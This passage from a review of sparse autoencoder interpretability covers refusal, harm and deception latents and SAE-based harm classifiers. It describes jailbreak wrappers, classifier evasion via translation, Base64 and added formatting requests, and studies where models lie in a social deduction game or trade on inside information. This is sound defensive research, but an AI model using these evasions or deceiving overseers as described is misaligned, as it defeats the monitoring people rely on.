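Weng and colleagues kept a latent if its precision was above 0.75 and its recall was above 0.2. Precision is the share of the queries activating the latent that contain the concept, and recall is the share of the queries containing the concept that activate the latent. When the groups with and without the concept are the same size, precision above 0.75 means that the latent is active more than three times as often on queries with the concept as on those without it. The invented command latent would pass with 0.8 on both measures,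 so the protection against confounds comes from the rewriting rather than the thresholds.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, went further and compared identical words in two contexts. They studied jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in other text, such as an instruction to play an evil character. The team's method, CC-Delta, averages each latent's activation over the tokens of the bare request and then over the same tokens inside the wrapper. The difference between the averages can't come from the words of the request, which are the same in both.

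They had 808 harmful requests from two benchmarks and used half of them, in five wrappers, to select latents. This gave 2,020 pairs. The selection had three steps:

1. Drop any latent that changes in more than 95% of pairs, since such a change probably reflects the templates in general.
2. Test whether each remaining latent's changes lean consistently in one direction.
3. Rank the latents that pass by the size of their median change divided by its standard deviation.

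The first step should also remove many position latents, because a wrapper moves the request further from the start of the text. The second step needs a correction for the number of tests. The smallest dictionary had about 65,000 latents, so a test at the 1% level would pass about 650 of them even if none were related to jailbreaks. Assogba and colleagues used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

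Because the third step uses the median change, a latent that changes in fewer than half the pairs scores zero, however large its changes are. This keeps a latent that reacts to only one of the five wrappers from ranking highly, which is useful if the aim is to find what jailbreaks have in common. But it would also discard a latent that matters only for an uncommon kind of request.

CC-Delta finds latents that respond to context, which may not concern harm. Some may track the model's assessment of the request, which a successful wrapper presumably changes. Others may track role-play or formatting instructions that several wrappers share. Every pair contains a harmful request, so the selection can't tell these apart. Putting harmless requests in the same wrappers would help, because a role-play latent should change for those too.

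Across four models, steering with the selected latents gave a better balance of safety and general ability than similar steering without a dictionary. Assogba and colleagues also report that comparing matched tokens worked better than averaging over the whole jailbreak prompt. But the method needs the request to appear word for word in the jailbreak, so they could not use it to select latents from jailbreaks that paraphrase the request.

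*SAFER* compares preferred and rejected answers to the same question. Its data consisted of about 102,000 such pairs from two safety datasets, and its dictionary had 16,384 latents. For each latent, the researchers added up the activations on the last token of every sentence and calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ is the total for preferred answers, h⁻ is the total for rejected ones, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across all latents. Without C, the score would depend only on the ratio of the totals, so a latent that is rarely active could get an extreme score. If C were 20 in the invented example, the harm latent would score 0.65 and the command latent 0.5.

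Both answers follow the same question, so a latent for the question's subject or grammar should mostly cancel out. The answers can still differ in length, politeness and wording. The totals are not adjusted for length, so if preferred answers had more sentences on average, a latent equally active in every sentence would get a positive score.

### Filtering the candidates

*SAFER* uses GPT-4o's ratings of safety relevance, from 1 to 5, to remove latents that separate the answers for reasons unrelated to safety. On 500 random latents, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. The 100 latents with the most extreme values of s were rated mostly near 5, while 100 random latents received ratings across the scale. The researchers kept 32 latents rated 5.

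This filter can remove a latent for list formatting, but it is less useful against latents for surface cues that occur in safety-related text. The rating instructions give both unsafe content and refusal as examples of a 5, the top rating. A latent for the words "I cannot provide" would therefore have a good chance of getting a 5, even if it had nothing to do with judging the request.

The ratings also don't show whether a latent is more active in preferred or rejected answers. GPT-4o described one of the selected latents as emphasising respect, consent and the avoidance of harm, but the researchers list it among those more active in rejected answers. In one of its examples, the rejected answer refuses to explain how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The latent may respond to cautionary language, which people reject when the question is harmless.

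To test the selected latents, the researchers used them to score preference pairs by how much they mattered for safety. They reversed the labels of the top-scoring 5% and trained a new reward model on the altered data. In the smaller of two models, accuracy on safety comparisons fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 90%. Reversing a random 5% had almost no effect on safety accuracy. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy to 94.2%, compared with 93.0% for random removal.

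These results show that the 32 latents together identify pairs from which a model learns about safety, but not that each latent represents more than a surface cue. Latents for refusal phrases could find many of the same pairs, since reversing a pair that prefers a refusal to a harmful answer would make the model less safe. The researchers compared their method with random selection, the reward model's own scores and ratings by GPT-4o-mini. Ranking pairs by a count of refusal phrases would have been another useful comparison.

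Habibi and colleagues warn that a latent above their threshold might track surface cues such as imperative phrasing, procedural structure or a formal register. To guard against this, they propose checking whether latents keep their predictive weight across three subsets of the prompts. They also propose that people reread the examples of any latent that turns out to matter and correct its label if necessary.

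Using three subsets mainly protects against chance results. All three come from the same 11,000 prompts, and one is a version of another with some refused prompts removed. In the invented example, any random half of the prompts would have roughly the same imbalance, so the command latent would score about 1.5 every time. Agreement between subsets shows that a pattern is stable in the collection, but a confound can also produce a stable pattern.

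Habibi and colleagues used the 75 latents in a regression to predict how likely the model was to begin its answer with "I can't". Two of the subsets are more informative because they contain only harmful prompts, so a latent can't gain weight from the difference between harmful and harmless collections. In the larger one, a latent labeled "Short imperative instruction framing" had the fourth-largest weight, and the weight was negative, so it predicted compliance. Rereading may have helped give this latent an accurate label, but the latent remained in the regression.

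A latent's regression weight doesn't show how changing that latent would affect refusals, though. Klerings and colleagues found that amplifying an imperative latent *increased* refusals. In Habibi and colleagues' regression, the largest positive weight belonged to a latent for general informational requests, even though that latent was negatively correlated with refusal in the raw data. They think its positive weight offset the negative weights of other latents.

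The regression also predicted refusals poorly. On the subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always predicting compliance. The model refused about 63% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, so predicting a refusal for every harmful prompt and compliance for every harmless one would have been right about 81% of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from using "I can't" as a stand-in for refusal, which misses about 12% of refusals. Even so, the latents selected for separating harmful from harmless prompts did not predict refusals well.

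### Choosing a dictionary before explaining it

Contrast pairs can also help researchers choose a dictionary. For each latent, Weng and colleagues calculated the share of pairs in which it was active on the original query but not on the rewritten one. They then counted the latents for which this share was above 25%, which requires no explanations. The dictionaries below each had 20,480 latents and came from the MLP output of one layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They differ in how many latents can be active per token:

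| Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | Latents above 25% | Safety latents found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The quick count predicted how these five dictionaries ranked in the final results. The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error had no safety latents that passed the filter, so choosing by reconstruction error would have been the worst way to find them. The quick count and the later filter both use contrast pairs, so some agreement between them is expected.

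Weng and colleagues also cut the cost of scoring explanations by 55%. Instead of asking a language model to predict a latent's value at every token, they split each query into eight segments and asked whether the latent was active in each one. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.8 with those from the token-by-token method. They explained 1,758 safety latents from five layers.

The explanations are only moderately accurate. With the best of three explaining models, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.33, and about 80% of explanations scored above 0.2, the level Weng and colleagues treat as interpretable. A large catalogue of latents with explanations of this quality is useful for searching, but anyone who relies on a particular entry should check it.

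Three of the latents, all active on the addresses of pornographic websites, show why. Weng and colleagues concluded that one responded to the meaning of an address and the other two to patterns in how addresses are written. None of the three was more than minimally active on onlyfans.com, although the model confidently classified it as an adult site. Anyone using these latents to measure what information the model had about that site would have got the wrong answer.

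### Selecting latents from a refusal

Some researchers start from the wording of a refusal instead of comparing requests. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a single example to find refusal latents in two small Qwen3 chat models. They took a request for a guide to hacking and supplied the answer "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with hacking into computer systems." They recorded which latents were active on the answer, kept those active on at least five of its tokens, and chose the one that worked best for steering. (They used a contrast set of harmful and harmless prompts only to choose the layer.)

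This procedure favours latents for apologetic phrasing. Latents for apologies, the first person, negation, formal language and hacking could all be active on that sentence, and there is no other answer to rule any of them out. Requiring five active tokens also favours latents that are active throughout a sentence over latents that mark the decision to refuse at a single point. The answer has about 14 tokens, so even a latent active on a random 30% of tokens has a 42% chance of qualifying.

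Timing is also a problem, because when a model writes its own refusal, most of what led to it has happened before the word "sorry" appears. Here the researchers wrote the answer, so the model may not have decided to refuse. The latents may reflect only that it was processing the text of a refusal.

The test for steering has a similar bias. He and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" anywhere, so an answer that apologised and then explained how to hack a computer would count. Steering the larger model with the chosen latent raised the refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts from 3% to 52%, which suggests the latent is better at producing refusals, or at least their wording, than at detecting harm.

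A small contrast set could separate apologies from refusals:

| | With an apology | Without an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | "No, that could get someone killed." |
| Compliance | "I'm sorry your parcel is late. Here is the refund form." | "Here is the refund form." |

A refusal latent should be active on both answers in the first row, and an apology latent on both answers in the first column. An apology latent may still be useful for studying how a model words its refusals.

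### What a well-matched comparison can establish

If the texts are well matched, a high score shows that a latent carries information about the label that the matched cues don't explain. This can be enough to use the latent as a detector on similar text, and is a good reason to examine it further. But the score could still reflect cues that nobody thought to match. Even if both sets have the same mix of commands and questions, the harmful prompts might mention more weapons or contain more spelling mistakes.

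What a high score means also depends on how the harmful and harmless texts differ. If the harmless texts include no requests about violence, a latent that responds to the topic of violence can score as high as one that tracks the model's assessment of harm.

Habibi and colleagues found a latent for requests that characterise religious and ethnic groups. The model refused 32% of the 50 prompts that activated this latent most, compared with a baseline of 43%. The latent seems to represent a sensitive subject without making a refusal more likely.

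Scoring latents one at a time can also miss a rare concept, such as the nerve agent, that a model represents by combining general features. The latent for each general feature may be common in harmless text and get a low score, even if the combination perfectly separates harmful text from harmless text.

Finally, a score can't show whether the model uses a latent. To choose a layer for their dictionary, Habibi and colleagues calculated a direction at each layer that separated harmful from harmless prompts, then tested the effect of removing it. The direction at layer 7 gave the best separation, with a d of 2.49, but the model still refused 9 of 16 harmful prompts without it. At layer 10, d was slightly lower, at 2.39, and removing the direction stopped all 16 refusals. The test was small, but the difference in effect was large, and the separation scores did not predict it.

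## Testing candidates by changing the text

Comparing harmful and harmless text leaves a short list of candidate latents, but any of them may still track a cue that nobody thought to match between the two sets. Researchers can test a candidate by editing texts and measuring how its activation changes. One kind of edit adds the suspected cue to text that lacks the concept, and another removes the cue but keeps the concept. A latent for threats should stay inactive when researchers add the word "knife" to a weather forecast, and stay active when they rewrite a blackmail letter without violent words.

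Ma and colleagues used both kinds of edit to test latents that seem to represent reasoning. By their criteria, a genuine reasoning latent must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, must not respond to phrases that merely accompany reasoning, such as "therefore", and must stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

### Inserting a latent's strongest tokens

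The reasoning text came from two datasets, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions, both with the reasoning written out. The other text came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Ma and colleagues cut the texts into 64-token chunks, ranked latents by Cohen's d and kept the top 100. They repeated this in 22 configurations, which combined six models with different layers, datasets and ranking methods. (In one configuration, only 78 latents met their minimum requirements.)

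For each candidate, they listed the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning text. They then inserted three of the top ten into ordinary text, either at the start, spread throughout or in place of random words. Other versions inserted short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They compared 500 altered chunks with 500 unaltered ones and classified each latent by its largest effect across eight such strategies. The last column below translates their cut-offs for an imagined latent that is either on or off and is active on 10% of unaltered chunks:

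| Class | Effect of insertion (Cohen's d) | Altered chunks on which the imagined latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 43% or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 29% to 43% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 17% to 29% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not statistically significant | below 17% |

In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. Taking the best of eight strategies favours larger effects, but with 500 chunks on each side, fewer than one latent in 100 should exceed 0.2 by chance.

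The totals include many weak responses, though. In the main configurations, 23% to 66% of candidates show large effects, but only 1% to 8% do in the two older Gemma 2 models. The inserted tokens also rarely account for all of a candidate's activation on reasoning text. In the main configuration with the fewest token-driven latents, insertion raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text.

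Ma and colleagues do not describe a control that inserted unrelated words. In the one configuration where they compared strategies, putting the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of latents. Any new opening might affect some latents, so inserting random words in the same place would show how much of the response depends on the particular tokens.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A latent that does not respond to a few inserted tokens can still respond to a longer pattern of wording. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 context-dependent latents from each configuration and gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, the tokens and passages that activated each one most. Gemini proposed a pattern that each latent might detect, then wrote five passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It also wrote five paraphrases of the reasoning passages that most activated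 the latent, which were meant to keep the logic and change the wording.

A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if it raised the latent above 50% of its highest value on the reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the latent stayed below 5% of that value. Results between the two cut-offs counted as neither. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three valid examples of each kind, and then judged the latent on all the evidence.

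None of the 248 latents tested at this stage in the main configurations met the criteria for a genuine reasoning latent, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 126 latents from the other configurations met the criteria either.

One of the 248 candidates was active on passages that began to plan an answer with "First, I need to". It was also active on a passage that began the same way but described coring an apple. Another candidate was active where the text broke a calculation into parts. Gemini activated it with instructions for packing china, in which the narrator wraps the plates "separately" and the cups "individually", and made it inactive by rewording the calculation.

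A long enough search will find some failures in almost any latent. If a latent stays active on 90% of paraphrases, and each paraphrase is an independent trial, the chance of at least three failures is 89% in 50 attempts but only 7% in ten. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 latents, and for 75% of these Gemini found three failures of each kind within two rounds, or ten paraphrases.

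Some of the published counterexamples are debatable. In one passage that was supposed to contain no reasoning, the narrator works out whether a car's tyres need air, which many people would call reasoning. One paraphrase replaces a plan for answering a question about context in AI with a statement that background information helps a system interpret a query. A latent that tracks reasoning should stop activating on that paraphrase. The published examples cover only one configuration, so it is hard to know how common such cases are. Still, they are a reason to conclude only that these latents depend heavily on wording, not that none of them has anything to do with reasoning.

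### How far the result reaches

The criteria are strict, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A latent that responds partly to reasoning and partly to its usual phrasing fails, even if it would be useful in practice. Ma and colleagues also judge each latent separately. Several latents might track reasoning together even if each one alone responds to a phrase, and a model might represent reasoning in a form that no single direction captures.

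Wording can also be part of a behaviour. When a model writes "wait" and then corrects itself, the word may help cause the correction. Ma and colleagues accept that language and reasoning are intertwined, and object only to treating a latent for the word as a latent for the reasoning process. Klerings and colleagues found that grammatical form can affect whether a model refuses, so a latent that tracks grammar can still be relevant to safety.

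Ma and colleagues also tried steering with the top three latents from one configuration. Accuracy on a set of competition maths problems was 26.7% without steering and 20%, 10% and 26.7% with the three latents. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. None of the latents improved accuracy, but strong steering in almost any direction can damage a model's answers, so the drops are weak evidence about what the latents represent.

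Counterexamples can also exploit flaws in the encoder. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input could alter the concepts read from a dictionary while barely changing the model's own activations. Gemini wrote ordinary prose and had no direct way to search for such flaws, so they are unlikely to explain most of its successes. Anyone using an automated search should check that the model's activations changed along with the latent.

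The largest gap for present purposes is that the subject was reasoning, and latents for harm or deception might pass where these failed.

### Evidence on safety latents

No published study appears to have put refusal, deception or harm latents through both stages. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues came closest in *The Secret Agenda* (2025), where they checked whether latents labelled as deception were active while a model lied.

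One study adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The model reads a transcript of earlier rounds and learns that it is the Fascist Leader. The other players then demand to know its faction, and it is more likely to win if it claims to be a Liberal. All 38 models in the study lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

In Gemma 2's public dictionaries, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The labels came from automated interpretation, so the deception latents may represent deception as a subject, as in news reports or stories, and have no connection with the model's own lies. Absorption could also explain their inactivity if a more specific latent covered this kind of lie.

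The secrecy latent may not be a better lie detector, because the game is about secret loyalties and the latent might be just as active for a Liberal who tells the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report that comparison, and they call their results preliminary.

In a separate experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues used 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information, then ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between replies that made the trade and replies that refused. The top latents included ones labelled "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". They suggest that these latents reflect ethical decision-making. A simpler explanation is that the latents respond to the quantity and trade command in any reply that places an order. A quick test would be to check whether they also activate on lawful trades.

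*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives better evidence on how often latents miss text they should respond to, though it covers latents in general. A language model read 15 passages that activated a latent and wrote ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The paper applies this measure to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B.

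Of 1,347 latents whose explanations scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. To check that the new passages were fair tests, annotators compared some that had not activated the latent with examples that had, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the non-activating passages indistinguishable from the latent's other examples, compared with 83% of the activating ones.

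About 94% of readable latents therefore respond to most new text that resembles their old examples. This is consistent with the results of Ma and colleagues, whose paraphrases deliberately avoided the original wording. A latent for "First, I need to" would respond to imitations because they would contain the phrase. Tian and colleagues also excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, which would remove many of the rare latents auditors care about.

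Researchers could test a supposed harm latent with a method from work on needless refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a language model to remove the harm from a request while keeping all its harmless content, then checks that no harm remains by requiring GPT-4o to answer the new version. If the latent is as active on the new version as on the original, it probably tracks the harmless context.

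### A procedure for a "deception" latent

Suppose the top examples of a latent all seem to concern deception, and an auditor hopes to use it to catch a model that is deceiving someone. The auditor can begin with token injection, adding the latent's strongest tokens to ordinary text and random words to a second copy. If only the first copy raises the activation, the latent responds to those tokens. That alone doesn't rule out a wider meaning, so the next step is to compare four groups of text:

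| Text | Expected if the latent tracks the model's own deception | What the opposite result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate summary of a novel about a con artist | inactive | The latent tracks deception as a subject |
| Honest text with the word "lie", such as "I won't lie, the repair will be expensive" | inactive | It tracks the word or the phrase |
| A false claim by the model in plain words, such as "I am a Snail" when its team is the Slugs | active | It misses at least this kind of deception |
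| The same claim when it is true | inactive | It tracks the game or the wording of the claim |

(The team names come from a version of the game that DeLeeuw and colleagues used to remove its political content.)

The combination of results matters more than any single one. A latent that is active on the first two groups but not the third probably represents the vocabulary of deception. One that is active on the novel but on neither of the next two groups probably represents the subject. Either kind of latent could help someone search documents, but neither would detect lies told in plain words. A latent that is active on all four groups may represent something as general as conversation between people. If a latent is inactive on all four, its top examples may have been misleading, or it may cover only one narrow kind of deception. The auditor should then check which other latents are active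 on the false claims, since one of them may have absorbed the feature.

The expected result in all four rows is encouraging but not proof. The first group needs some care, because a latent that tracks whether *anyone* in the text is deceiving someone might be active on both the con artist's dialogue and the model's own lies. Such a latent would be more useful than one that tracks the subject of deception. Comparing scenes in which the con artist lies with scenes in which he tells the truth would separate the two. In the last two groups, the auditor should swap the teams so that "Snail" is the true answer as often as the false one, because otherwise a latent for slugs could pass the test.

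Adding more honest texts would make the test harder. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) wrote honest passages that resemble deception on the surface, including sarcasm, recitation and translation. These passages often triggered two linear probes for deception, and latents could well have the same weakness.

False claims also differ from true ones in ways that have nothing to do with deception. Three sets of test questions by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, reverse some of the usual associations:

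- **Probability:** A model normally finds true answers more likely than false ones. Here, it first reads examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so a false answer becomes the likely one.
- **Obedience:** The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.
- **A character's belief:** The model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, with no instruction to say so. The false answer now agrees with the character.

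Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, and each failed on at least one set. A deception latent that passes the four-group test but reacts more to "(13)" than to "[11]" is probably tracking disobedience. To use the third set, the auditor must also decide what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the answer fits the character it is playing.

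Finally, some of the false claims should come from a model that nobody told to lie. Instructions to deceive are an easy cue, and they may produce a different state from spontaneous deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measures how often a lie detector scored a deceptive answer above a truthful answer to the same prompt, where 50% is guessing. The rate was between 90% and 100% for instructed lies, but fell to between 53% and 72% for spontaneous lies, depending on the model and the detector's training data. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers were spontaneous, so a combined score would have hidden most of this drop.

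The number of texts limits what the auditor can conclude. If the latent is inactive on all 50 honest texts in a test, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Over 10,000 honest replies, that would be nearly 600 false alarms.

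## Classifiers built on features

The most direct use for a latent that represents harm is to flag harmful text. Researchers test this by choosing latents on one collection of text and measuring them on another, which should expose latents that only track a cue specific to the first. The usual baseline is a linear probe on the model's raw activations. A probe can use any direction in the residual stream, whereas a classifier built on a few latents is limited to directions from the dictionary. In most tests so far, this restriction has not made latents more reliable on unfamiliar text, although several teams expected it to.

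### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

Early evidence from 2024 was mildly encouraging. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained logistic regressions on either latents or raw activations from the same layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on data that included other synthetic sets and one set called "human". They asked readers to treat the results like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

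With max pooling, latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. On the human set, using only the last token worked better, and in Claude 3 Sonnet the raw activations did slightly better than latents. Max pooling gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, so the classifier may have had more chances to fit quirks of the synthetic text.

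Latents had their clearest advantage when the team translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in Base64. The latent classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.) The dictionary in this test was trained on text that was 90% biology. Adding more biology to the training text also helped on every set except the human one.

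Because people can interpret latents, Bricken and colleagues could also see what the classifier relied on. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on requests for academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headers. It was active on 10% to 15% of prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. When they removed this latent and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several synthetic sets but not on the human one, as would be expected if formatting correlated with harmlessness only in the synthetic text.

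When harmful prompts included added formatting requests, both kinds of classifier rated almost all of the prompts harmless. The classifier on raw activations had therefore learned the same cue as the classifier on latents, and using latents only made the cue visible.

The team also found that a classifier trained only on the reconstruction error performed about as well as one trained on the latents. This may be because the sparsity penalty shrinks each latent's value, which leaves part of every feature in the error. Either way, an auditor who reads only the latents can miss information about harm.

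### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more demanding test, in which they tried to detect user requests for harmful help, whether or not the model complies. They took harmful training prompts from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca.

They then made the task harder by putting some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and turning some harmful text into harmless requests, for example by asking the model only to count the words. A latent for dangerous words would therefore be active on both harmful and harmless examples. To test the classifiers on a new distribution, they used other datasets, two unseen jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, one of which was to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 in the new distribution.

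A linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on a new distribution. No single sparse autoencoder latent could fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new distribution. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the latents would do better there. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

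Linear probes trained on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation had a slightly lower AUC than probes trained on the original activations. The difference was only 0.001 on the training data but 0.048 on the new distribution. The dictionary therefore lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts, and testing only on familiar prompts would not have revealed this.

Smith and colleagues suspect several causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would work poorly. It may be simple, but current latents may capture it poorly, or it may depend on directions missing from the dictionary. A dictionary may also represent misleading cues as well as it represents harm. If so, limiting a classifier to a few latents does not make it more likely to use the ones that represent harm.

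Latents were more useful for finding faults in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two groups responded to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, while the HarmBench prompts were all instructions, an actual case of the imbalance between commands and questions described earlier. The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the classifiers. This cleanup also benefited the linear probes, so their near-perfect scores partly depend on a dictionary. Because the fault was in the data, a dictionary for any similar model could have exposed it.

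After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. They wrote that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, although SAEs were not useless.

### Frequent latents that nobody can read

The DeepMind team also identified a flaw in the usual way of measuring a dictionary's readability, which is to average the explanation scores of a random sample of latents. This gives a latent active on half of all tokens the same weight as one active on a single token in a million, even though someone reading the latents for a particular prompt will see the frequent one far more often.

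Suppose 990 latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens and have an explanation score of 0.9, while ten others are each active on 50% of tokens and have a score of 0.1. The plain average is 0.89. Weighted by how often each latent is active, the average is 0.23. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

A common sparsity penalty allows such latents because it counts only the total number of active latents. One latent active on 50% of tokens costs the same as 500 latents active on 0.1% each. The team added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

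penalty = λ Σ (p_i + p_i²/p₀)

Here p_i is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, and p₀ is the frequency at which the second term equals the first. With p₀ = 0.1, the penalty on the frequent latent is now about six times the combined penalty on the 500 rare ones.

The penalty largely removed latents active on more than about 10% of tokens and slightly reduced reconstruction accuracy. Frequency-weighted readability stayed the same or improved. But the penalty may only split a frequent, unreadable latent into several rarer, equally unreadable ones. It may also remove something real, since Sun and colleagues found evidence that many dense latents reflect structure in the model.

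### A comparison on 113 datasets

Harmful intent may be a task poorly suited to dictionaries. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including whether a headline had made the front page and whether an athlete played basketball. To build each SAE probe, they chose up to 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

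With so many tasks and methods, some SAE probe is bound to win somewhere by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who considers adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods. For each task, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data and only then checks its test score. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would pick an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would fall slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no average gain when training data were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison on data with deliberately wrong labels, SAE probes did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

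They also often did worse on eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it was inactive on the French phrase. Yet the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude worked in several languages, as did the bioweapons classifier. Each latent therefore needs to be tested separately in other languages.

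The living-room latent failed although it was clearly relevant to the task. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank eight latents by relevance so they could drop the irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on new text by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for another task. Moving to new text had lowered the AUC by much more, so surface cues from irrelevant latents explained only a small part of the drop.

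Their experiments also suggest that much of the apparent advantage of SAE probes in Anthropic's earlier results came from access to more tokens. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. Max pooling the latents across tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens in a prompt to use.

An ordinary probe can substitute for an SAE even in debugging data. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent active mainly on punctuation separated them with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it, too, was most active on punctuation. A dictionary still has some practical advantages. Neuronpedia already provides explanations for many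 latents, and a group of latents can reveal several cues separately, while a probe mixes them in one direction.

In one unusual case, a single latent outperformed an ordinary probe. The latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, and its activations often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a grammar dataset. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Where the vote and the label differed, the latent was considerably more accurate than the probe, plausibly because the probe was trained on the wrong labels and the dictionary was not. However, an ordinary probe could also identify many of the mislabelled sentences.

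### Objections to the comparison

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues argued that such comparisons favour probes by design. A linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a human concept when clean labels are available, while an SAE is trained without labels and loses part of the activation. The model's own concept of harm may also differ slightly from the annotators'. If so, a latent for the model's concept would match the annotators' labels less well but predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter suggested testing whether latents can predict refusals.

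This would be a fairer test of whether latents are the model's own units, but the evidence for it is weak so far. The latents that Habibi and colleagues selected predicted refusals poorly, although they tested only one small model and one way of choosing latents. The objection is also less convincing when the goal is to detect harmful requests, because the annotators' concept is then the one the classifier should detect.

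In the same discussion, a developer of the SHIFT method gave a different defence, arguing that interpretability is most valuable when researchers know about a misleading cue but have no data that separate it from the concept they want. An ordinary probe trained on the data they do have cannot distinguish the two, but a person reading latents might.

### Removing a known cue with SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They used short biographies and trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman. The labels therefore fitted gender as well as profession. SHIFT tries to fix the classifier without any biographies of female professors or male nurses:

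1. Train the classifier on the biased data.
2. Use attribution and similar methods to find the latents that most affect its answers.
3. Have a person read examples for each of these latents and mark those irrelevant to profession. A latent for "she" would go, while one for hospital work would stay.
4. Set the marked latents to zero while the model runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

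Marks and colleagues tested the result on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column below shows how often the answer matched the stereotype of "professor" for a man and "nurse" for a woman, with 50% being ideal.

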